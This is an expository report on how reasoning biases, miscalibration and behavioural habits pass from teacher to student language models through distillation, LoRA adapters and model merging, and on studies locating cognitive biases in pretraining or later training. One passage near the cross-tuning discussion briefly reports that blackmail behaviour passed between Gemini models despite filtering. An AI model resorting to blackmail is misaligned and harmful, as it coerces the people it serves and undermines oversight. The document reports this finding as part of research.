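# How reasoning biases pass from teacher to student models through distillation and adapter merging

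## Distillation, adapters, merging and calibration: the background

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce what another model, the teacher, writes or the probabilities it assigns. Developers use it to put much of a large model's ability into a smaller, cheaper one. They can also avoid training a whole model from scratch by freezing an existing model and training a small add-on, called an adapter, or by averaging the weights of several finished models (the weights are the numbers, often billions, that determine what a model computes). These methods are cheap because they reuse earlier work, but that work may have faults. A teacher that sticks too firmly to its first guess, or that reports 90% confidence when it is right 70% of the time, produces training material with those faults. It is hard to predict from the method alone whether the student will pick them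 up, and how strongly.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of them becomes the next token. Training on a very large body of text (pretraining) produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions and converse produces an instruct model. Much of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, which uses example prompts paired with completions, the responses the model should write.

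### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest kind of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on completions that the teacher wrote. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it for machine translation. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the teacher's completion, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

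$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x).$$

The loss falls as the student gives more probability to each token the teacher wrote. If the teacher gave 60% to one word and 40% to another, the training text contains only the word that was chosen, with no information about the alternative. The proportions emerge over many sampled completions, and *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But a single completion per prompt is a small sample. Kim and Rush trained on the most probable translation that a search could find, and in their German–English data the teacher assigned an average probability of 1.3% to the output of the simplest search.

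Training on the teacher's text is practical because the developer needs no access to the teacher's internals, and people or programs can read the completions and discard the bad ones. This filtering looks like a safeguard against inherited faults.

The second method gives the student the teacher's whole probability distribution at every position:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_t \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

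where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y$ comes from a fixed collection of texts. The inner sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero when the two agree. Here the student also learns which tokens the teacher nearly chose and which it all but ruled out.

That extra information can reveal a lot about how the teacher generalises. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes an image classifier that is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. To give such small probabilities more influence in training, Hinton and colleagues flattened both models' distributions with a setting called temperature. In one experiment, they distilled a network for reading handwritten digits into a smaller one, leaving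 every image of a 3 out of the smaller network's training set. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and most of its errors arose because one constant in its output layer was too low. After the researchers raised that constant, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s, though they chose the value that worked best on the same test set, which inflates the figure somewhat. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. A student can therefore pick up a teacher's judgements about things that its training examples never show.

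A weakness of both methods is that the student trains on text that someone else wrote, but then has to continue from its own. If it makes an early mistake that its teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it hasn't been trained on, and it makes further mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a classic worst-case result from imitation learning: a small error rate $\epsilon$ per step can lead to a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, so the problem is worst for long outputs.

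On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \Big[ \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over completions that the student samples. A token that the student found likely and the teacher finds unlikely raises the loss. Thinking Machines uses this version, which estimates the reverse KL divergence, with the two models' places swapped. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats the source of the text and the choice of divergence as separate settings, and its basic on-policy loss keeps forward KL on the student's text. Averaged over student sizes, its method improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods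 did in summarisation, and by 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning. On-policy distillation also takes less compute than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for right answers. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, in which a model scored 74.4% on a contest-mathematics test after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, against 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

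In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher penalises the tokens that begin the wrong lines of thought, but barely penalises the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. The score measures how probable each token is under the teacher, so correctness affects it only through that probability. The student can also pick up the teacher's habits this way. LMSYS (2026), an open-source research group, set the reward for correct answers to zero and still found that a student adopted its teacher's shorter reasoning traces (the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer). Filtering the teacher's writing could not have caught this habit, because the student wrote all the training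 text.

The choice of divergence probably matters for biases too. A small student often cannot match its teacher exactly, in which case forward KL favours covering the teacher's full range of outputs, including its rarer tendencies, while reverse KL favours concentrating on the teacher's most likely outputs. Song and Zheng point out that when only the sampled token is scored, a low score pushes the student away from that token without indicating a better one. A phrase that the teacher favours but the student almost never writes gets little direct reinforcement. On-policy distillation therefore probably strengthens the student's existing tendencies more readily than it introduces new ones, but this prediction comes from the formula and needs testing.

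### Adapters

In many distillation experiments the student's original weights never change. The researchers train an adapter instead, nearly always by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and adds a trained change:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

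If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions the change can use, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first.

The saving comes from keeping $r$ small. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. The proportion is similar for a whole model. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalised models for phones, describes a rank-16 adapter with 17.4 million parameters on a base of 1.7 billion, or about 1%. Hu and colleagues reasoned that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3.

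When a student learns through an adapter, the matrices $B$ and $A$ contain everything it learned from its teacher, including any bias. The adapter file is small and easy to publish and attach to other models. The low rank also limits what the student can learn, so a result obtained with an adapter may not hold for a student whose weights were all trained.

### Four operations that go by the name of merging

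Practitioners use "merging" loosely. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to a widely used software library, uses the word both for folding an adapter into its base model and for blending several adapters into a new one. Its *Model merging* guide uses "model merging" for the blending. Anyone asking whether a bias survives "merging" has to know which operation was used. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, $W_0'$ belongs to a checkpoint other than the one the adapter was trained on, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the full sets of weights of two models.

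| Operation | Resulting weights | Did anyone train that model? |
|---|---|---|
| Folding an adapter into its own base | $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Combining adapters | $W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\alpha_i}{r_i} B_i A_i$ | No |
| Attaching an adapter to a different checkpoint | $W_0' + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | No |
| Interpolating whole models | $(1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2$ | No |

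Hu and colleagues fold an adapter into a model by adding $BA$ to the frozen weights, so that the model runs as fast as an ordinary one. They can subtract $BA$ again later. In exact arithmetic, folding doesn't change the model's function, so it should preserve any bias in the adapter. *BYOD* (2026) found similar scores for one model with its adapter loaded and with the adapter folded in, though its tests were too noisy to attribute small differences to folding.

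Rounding can erase much of an adapter's effect when it is folded into the model's weights, if the trained change is very small. Computers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4 to 0.8% of the weight. A change of less than half that step is rounded away. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, folded a deliberately tiny adapter into a model of 120 billion parameters. Only 2.6% of the weights in the adapted parts changed, and the update lost about two thirds of its size. In a release with coarser 8-bit and 4-bit storage, it lost 93%. The surviving update also pointed in a rather different direction from the trained one. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain after folding. Larger updates survive better, so an adapter trained hard enough to instil a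 strong bias should lose less. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model with its adapter folded into 4-bit weights scored about the same as the model with no adapter.

The practical lesson is to measure the model that people will run. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that folding into BF16 moved the results of 48 of their 51 checkpoints by more than a preset tolerance.

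Combining adapters is different because each was trained alone. One may have learned arithmetic and another legal writing, with neither adjusted to the other. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) defines the direct form of merging as a weighted sum of the updates in each layer, with every weight $\lambda_i$ equal to 1 by default. The sum's effect is complicated because each layer feeds its output to the next, so a disturbance in an early layer changes what the later parts of both adapters receive. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) notes that models tuned with LoRA tend to merge less well than fully tuned ones, often with a large loss of performance.

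An adapter can also be applied to a checkpoint it wasn't trained on, such as a newer version of the same base model, or the instruct model when the adapter was trained on the base. The matrices must have matching shapes, which rules out many upgrades. *Heirloom* describes an upgrade in which the new base has fewer layers, most of them of a different type, so the old adapter can't be attached. *ReLoRA* (2026) found that when the shapes match, success depends on how the base has changed. The adapter was fitted to the original model's internal representations, so if an update changes those, the same adapter weights have a different effect.

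Interpolation mixes every weight of two whole models in a proportion $t$. It generally fails for models trained from separate random starts, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Two such networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders, and averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Models tuned from the same pretrained weights keep the same order. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the half-and-half average: under smoothness assumptions, its loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most $\frac{K}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$, where $K$ limits how sharply the loss curves. Averaging models that have stayed close to the same pretrained weights therefore adds little loss. But the bound covers only overall loss, so a merged model may predict text as well as the two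 original models and still have more or less of a particular bias than either.

### What counts as a reasoning bias

A reasoning bias is a systematic departure from sound inference or judgement. Examples include anchoring, in which an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand shifts an estimate towards it, and confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already supposes. "Systematic" means that the errors lean in a predictable direction, so an experimenter can usually expose the bias by changing something that should not affect the answers and observing which way they shift.

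Gupta and colleagues measured one such bias by taking multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, adding a groundless hint that named a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is B", and counting how often the model switched to it. Their results also show that such a score can mislead. Training the models to ignore hints reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones, which a test with only wrong hints would not reveal. One trained model answered D on 54% of questions with no hint. Such a model seems to resist hints towards A, B and C even though its judgement is no better.

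Ordinary errors have no such pattern. A model whose long multiplication answers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low is inaccurate but not biased in this sense. A social bias is a difference in how a model treats or describes people according to the group they belong to. Unequal treatment defines it, though it can also involve bad inference, as when a model guesses someone's job from their sex. Behavioural habits are tendencies in style, preference or conduct that need not involve any inference, such as a preference for owls, short reasoning traces, or the date confusion that a Google DeepMind study found passing between Gemini models despite filtering. These categories can overlap. This report includes habits because they spread by the same routes as biases and provide some of the clearest evidence about those routes.

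### Measuring transmission against a neutral teacher

A student that shows a bias after learning from a biased teacher may not have acquired it from the teacher. It may have had the bias since pretraining, or fine-tuning on that kind of text may produce the bias whoever writes the text. Training a second student in the same way on the outputs of a neutral teacher controls for these other causes. The neutral teacher should match the first in everything except the bias. Transmission is then measured as the difference in bias between the two students.

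In a hypothetical example, the biased teacher shows the bias on 60% of test questions, its student on 35%, and the neutral teacher's student on 15%. The biased teacher therefore transmitted 35 − 15 = 20 percentage points. If its student had matched it exactly, the teacher would have transmitted 60 − 15 = 45 points, so the student took on 20/45, or 44%, of the gap. Someone who looked only at the biased teacher's student would have attributed all 35 points to the teacher. This share of the gap becomes unreliable when the gap is small, and it can exceed 100% if a student shows the bias more often than its teacher.

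Comparing the student with its own untrained state takes less compute, but it can be badly misleading. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on lists of numbers written by teachers instructed to love a certain animal, and used the model without its adapter as the baseline. That model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training with a rank-2 adapter on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 1.0%. A love of wolves is unlikely to explain this drop, which was probably caused by training on number lists itself. At rank 4 the figure was 9.1%, which looks like no effect when compared with the untrained model. But if a neutral teacher's student would also have dropped to about 1%, then the wolf-loving teacher's influence raised the figure by about 8 percentage points.

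The two teachers must be matched carefully, because tuning one to be biased may also make it less accurate or more long-winded, which could harm its student's performance. One pair of students is also seldom enough. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the training seed, so a comparison needs several freshly generated datasets.

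Measuring a student's accuracy can't replace measuring the bias directly. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the students' performance in mathematics did not correlate significantly with how often they gave their teacher's answers. Good students did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. The researchers compared the steps by overlap in wording, a crude measure because two sound solutions can use different words. Still, a student may do well while copying little from its teacher, and presumably one can also copy a lot and do badly.

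### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure it states in words, and the two can differ.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

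$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \, \big| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \big|,$$

where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. Take 100 answers, 60 of them at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If 42 of the 60 are right, that group's accuracy is 0.70 and its gap 0.20. If 22 of the 40 are right, the accuracy is 0.55 and the gap 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence here is 0.78, and 64 answers out of 100 are right, so the gap is 0.14, the same as the ECE, because both groups are overconfident. If 36 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, accuracy would have been 0.78 and the gap zero, but the ECE would have risen to 0.24. It is worth having both measures because the ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors, and errors in opposite directions cancel in the overconfidence gap.

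Neither figure measures a model's accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. The ECE also depends somewhat on where the boundaries between groups are set, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

Distillation can produce a poorly calibrated student even when the teacher is well calibrated. Thinking Machines, citing earlier work, warns that a student trained on a teacher's text may pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. For example, if a teacher is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, a weaker student that copies this confidence but is right on only 60% of the questions has an overconfidence gap of 0.30.

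## Do cognitive biases come from the training data or from the student's own pretraining?

Pretraining text contains many human errors of judgement, so a student may already have a cognitive bias before it learns from any teacher. Early evidence, however, pointed to instruction training as the source. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruct versions on the certainty effect (preferring a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average), belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) and the decoy effect (choosing differently between two options when a clearly inferior one is added). On a scale from −1 to 1, the certainty effect rose from 0.03 in the base model Mistral-7B to 0.29 in its instruct version. Belief bias on valid arguments rose from −0.03 in Google's T5 to 0.50 in its instruct version, Flan-T5.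 The decoy results were more mixed, but the researchers concluded that instruction training introduces or amplifies such biases.

However, a base model can also score near zero because its answers don't depend on the question, so an irrelevant detail in the question can't change them. In the decoy test, one of the GPT-3 base models chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Instruction training may make a model's answers depend on the question enough for an existing bias to show. The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently, using the probabilities of set answers for base models and written answers for tuned ones. They left open where the biases come from.

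### Scoring a bias with a control question

Each of these tests pairs a neutral control question with a treatment version that adds an irrelevant detail. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such pairs for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, covering 30 biases and all set in management decisions. In one anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company allocating a budget for promoting a new service. In the control, the model chooses an allocation from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 87%.

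The simplest form of the score is

$$s = \frac{a_{\text{treatment}} - a_{\text{control}}}{\max(a_{\text{treatment}},\, a_{\text{control}})},$$

where the two values of $a$ are the model's answers. The sign is reversed for biases that predict a lower answer under treatment, so a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. If a model allocates 40% in the control and 60% after seeing the anchor, it scores 20/60, or 0.33. Dividing by the larger answer makes the score sensitive to where on the scale the answers fall. A shift from 10% to 20% scores 0.50, but a shift from 80% to 90% scores only 0.11.

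For the certainty effect and belief bias, the score is a difference between two percentages. A model that chooses the target answer in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests where biases come from using a method called cross-tuning. The method takes two base models and their respective instruction datasets, then finetunes each model separately on each dataset. If biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar biases regardless of the dataset.

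The base models were T5-11B and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. T5's usual instruction dataset is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo's is Tulu-2, which is mostly conversations with an assistant. The researchers chose this pair partly because the released, fully tuned versions had contrasting biases. Flan-T5 scored 0.17 on the certainty effect and 0.50 on belief bias with valid arguments, while the tuned OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32. On belief bias with invalid arguments, both scores were positive, at 0.39 for Flan-T5 and 0.53 for OLMo.

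Full training was too expensive, so the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used adapters, trying ranks from 64 to 512. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, then measured 32 biases in the twelve students, the 30 from Malberg and colleagues plus the certainty effect and belief bias.

Scores varied considerably across seeds. Averaged over the 32 biases, the standard deviation across seeds was between about 0.08 and 0.13 in the four groups. The researchers estimate that a score has to be more than about 0.09 from zero to count as a bias, so chance in training could often create or remove one. On status-quo bias, for example, the three OLMo students trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so someone who had trained only the third would have reported the opposite bias.

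Averaging over seeds recovered some of the pattern. The adapter-trained students' mean scores correlated with those of the released, fully trained models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers call these correlations strong, but when squared, they show that the students' scores account for only about a quarter and a third of the variation in the originals' scores. Some of Flan-T5's largest biases were much weaker in its adapter-trained copies, which averaged 0.19 on both in-group bias and status-quo bias, compared with 0.90 and 0.86 for the original. This was even though the copies had recovered more than 85% of the original's gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge that was also the main criterion for choosing the training settings.

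### Grouping by base model and by dataset

Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and testing which labels grouped the points better. Their main measure was the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to those in the other group, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap.

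Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the base-model grouping beat 95% of random relabellings. A clustering algorithm that divided the models into two groups without using labels also scored 0.104. When the researchers used separate scores for each management scenario, the algorithm's clusters matched the two base models with only two exceptions.

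The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction data makes minor adjustments. The ranking supports a larger role for the base model, but grouping models by base gives a silhouette score of 0.104, which means the two groups overlap heavily. Models with different bases were on average about 12% further apart than models with the same base, and the equivalent difference for instruction data was about 4%. Most of the distance between any two models was therefore largely unrelated to either factor, and seed variation probably accounts for a good part of it. On the scenario scores, the gap between the two factors was smaller (0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for instruction data), and the effect of instruction data was also statistically significant.

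An overall ranking can also hide differences between biases. The table shows averages over three seeds for five of the 32 biases, chosen because they show clear patterns.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
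| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect (answering differently when the same facts appear as gains or as losses), hindsight bias and belief bias depend on the base model and hardly at all on the training data. Loss aversion depends mostly on the training data. All six students trained on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than all six trained on Flan. Negativity bias also depended on the data on average, though its scores varied a lot between seeds.

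Some of these patterns may occur only in the adapter-trained students. The released Flan-T5 scores higher on framing than the released OLMo (0.44 versus 0.35). The released OLMo also shows no loss aversion, although it was trained on Tulu-2. Belief bias is the most convincing evidence that a bias comes from pretraining, because all the OLMo students had negative scores, all the T5 students had positive scores, and the released models differ in the same direction.

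The study compares only two base models, T5 and OLMo, which differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so it can't isolate the effect of pretraining. The training setup may also have weakened the effect of the training data on T5, because the researchers cut its training answers off at 128 tokens. An average Tulu-2 example is about 1,100 tokens long, including the prompt, so T5 probably saw only the beginning of many answers. This might explain why a plot of the scores shows some separation by dataset among the OLMo students but none among the T5 students.

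A replication avoids several of these problems. Itzhak and colleagues tested six models that other groups had released, all fully trained without adapters. Three were based on Llama-2-7B and three on Mistral-7B, which are similar in size and design. Each had been trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. The silhouette was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by dataset. The same ranking appearing again is encouraging, but six models can't establish much. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would match one random relabelling in ten and fail the researchers' 95% test.

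### How far this was a distillation experiment

Cross-tuning tests distillation only to the extent that models wrote the training data. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, list the sources of Tulu-2. Adding up their figures shows that about 214,000 of some 330,000 examples, or 65%, came from sources written at least partly by OpenAI's models. ShareGPT supplied 114,000 of these. *Atlas-Chat* (2024), which describes the same mixture, attributes its ShareGPT conversations to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and its 20,000 Code-Alpaca examples to an older model, text-davinci-003. Most of the rest of Tulu-2, about 100,000 examples, came from Flan, which *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) classes as human-written.

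OLMo and T5 therefore learned either from people or from a mixture of people and several OpenAI models. The difference between the two resulting versions of each model is a rough estimate of what the OpenAI models contributed. But Flan is a poor neutral baseline because it differs from Tulu-2 in format, subject and answer length, and also makes up almost a third of Tulu-2.

The Llama-2 and Mistral comparison provides even less evidence about teachers. Tulu-2 contains a full copy of ShareGPT, and most of its other model-written text also comes from OpenAI models. The two datasets therefore had largely the same teachers, so similar biases in their students are unsurprising. If one dataset had come from a teacher with very different biases, the data might have had more effect on the students' biases.

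Itzhak and colleagues (2023) found positive belief bias scores on valid arguments for two of these teachers, 0.21 for text-davinci-003 and 0.15 for GPT-4 (which saw one example question first). Yet OLMo's score was negative after training on Tulu-2, and about equally negative after training on Flan. The OpenAI text in Tulu-2 therefore seems to have done little to make OLMo's belief bias more like its teachers'. But much of that text has nothing to do with judging arguments, so it may have given OLMo few chances to learn the bias.

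Neither comparison swaps one teacher for another while keeping the prompts and the student the same. Such a swap can change the student's traits, as when date confusion and blackmail passed between Gemini models despite filtering. The cross-tuning results show that two ordinary instruction datasets changed the overall pattern of biases less than a change of base model did, but they don't set an upper limit on what a strongly biased teacher could pass on.

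### Evidence from newer models

All four base models in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards. More recent work supports the role of pretraining for some biases but not others.

The best evidence that biases come from pretraining concerns social stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured them at more than 780 points in the training of several model families. At each point, it tested whether the model assigned higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or to its opposite. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level, including through supervised fine-tuning and later stages. Preferences also tended to be stronger for sentence pairs whose stereotyped wording was more common in the pretraining text, which suggests that models pick up stereotypes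 along with ordinary patterns of word use.

Yahia and colleagues also added noise to a model's internal representation of the group named in a sentence, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original activity at one point in the model to see how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from the instruct version restored the preference in the base model about as well as the base model's own activity did, and copying from the base model to the instruct version gave a similar result. Instruction training therefore seems to have left the underlying representation almost intact. But these tests compare the probabilities of sentences, and a model might keep a stereotyped association without acting on it when asked for a decision.

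A different bias did appear late in training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct through each stage and found that a bias towards harmless options stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning. It then jumped during preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. A sister model built for reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its preference data consisted of ranked solutions to reasoning tasks, whereas the Instruct model's consisted of ranked chat responses, so the content of the preference data was probably responsible.

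Later training also seems to matter a great deal for choices about risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between gambles and found that they fell into two clusters. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and changing the order or the gain-or-loss framing made little difference, whereas conversational models were sensitive to both. Among the leading commercial models, choices correlated above 0.8 within a cluster and typically at 0.6 or below between clusters. The clusters did not correspond to developers or model families, and the conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B landed in different ones. The test used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it is weak evidence about biases in general. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining settles a model's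 biases. Extensive training in mathematical reasoning may change a model much more than a modest adapter does.

### Why the direction of a bias matters

In 2024, most models were biased in the same direction as humans. Across the 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested, the average score was 0.39 for anchoring, 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used 30 items from the same benchmark to test seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Anchoring still ran in the human direction in all seven, with an average of 0.16, but four other biases ran in the opposite direction in every model: framing (−0.34), loss aversion (−0.59), confirmation bias (−0.14) and escalation of commitment (−0.07), which means persisting with a failing project because of what one has already put into it. The sixth bias, the availability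 heuristic, was close to zero.

Kraishan used only five items per bias, and only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Kraishan also sampled ten answers to each question and divided the shift by the length of the scale, so the sizes of the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, but using a different divisor can't reverse a score's sign. Kraishan suggests that heavy training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality, but did not test this explanation.

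The experiment mainly tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias, and it found no sign that it does. Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts in any of the four families. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found that framing has little effect on reasoning models. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble, while a question about a manager's budget has no such answer.

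These reversals make it risky to measure inheritance by the size of a bias without its sign. Suppose a teacher scores −0.40 on framing, its student scores 0, and an identical student of a neutral teacher scores 0.20. The first student is 0.20 closer to the biased teacher than the second is, which is a third of the 0.60 gap between that teacher and the second student. Someone who recorded only sizes would see no bias in the first student and some in the second, and could wrongly conclude that the biased teacher had removed its student's bias.

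Random answers can also look like bias if only the size of the score is measured. When Malberg and colleagues scored a program that answered at random, its average signed score was about zero, but its average unsigned score was 0.54, higher than the 0.36 average for real models. A student whose training had gone badly wrong could also look heavily biased. In signed averages, however, biases in opposite directions cancel out. It would be more informative to check whether the student shifts on the same items as its teacher, and in the same direction.

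If recent teachers do lean against the human direction, the sign of a student's bias might also help show where the bias came from. If a student turned negative on framing after distillation, that bias would be harder to attribute to human writing. But OLMo turned negative on belief bias even when it learned from Flan, without such a teacher, so a reversed sign can't replace the comparison with a neutral teacher's student.

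## Confirmation bias: training a student on a teacher's better tests

Itzhak and colleagues found that swapping instruction datasets affected bias less than changing the base model, but those datasets were not designed to change a particular bias. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce confirmation bias. They measured it in a guessing game, found a prompt that reduced it, and trained students on what models wrote under that prompt. The teacher has less of the bias than the student, so any transmission of its behavior reduces the student's bias.

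### The hidden-rule game

The game comes from a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted.

Suppose a player guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but the player learns little, because it would also be yes if the rule were "even numbers" or "numbers going up by two". Testing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, which refutes the guess because 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit it. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits the player's guess also fits this rule, so tests like 8, 10, 12 could never have exposed the mistake.

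In the version for language models, the model alternates for 45 rounds between stating its current guess and proposing a triple. Each starting triple fits four different rules, any of which may be the hidden one. Jhaveri and colleagues score the bias with a ratio:

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{number of tests that contradict the current guess}}{\text{number of tests that fit the current guess}}$$

The ratio of tests that contradict the guess to tests that fit it is calculated from the pooled tests of all games, up to the first correct guess in each. A low ratio means strong confirmation bias. At 0.15, for example, about one test in eight contradicts the guess. In Wason's study the ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the rest.

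The ratio has a known weakness, which Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can refute it. Say the starting triple is 2, 4, 8, the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "each number divides the next". The triple 3, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. The triple 9, 5, 3 doesn't fit the guess and gets a no, as the guess predicts. The ratio counts 9, 5, 3 as the unbiased test, even though it is less useful here. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this because their rules are mostly broad, but a few, such as "all cube numbers", are narrow.

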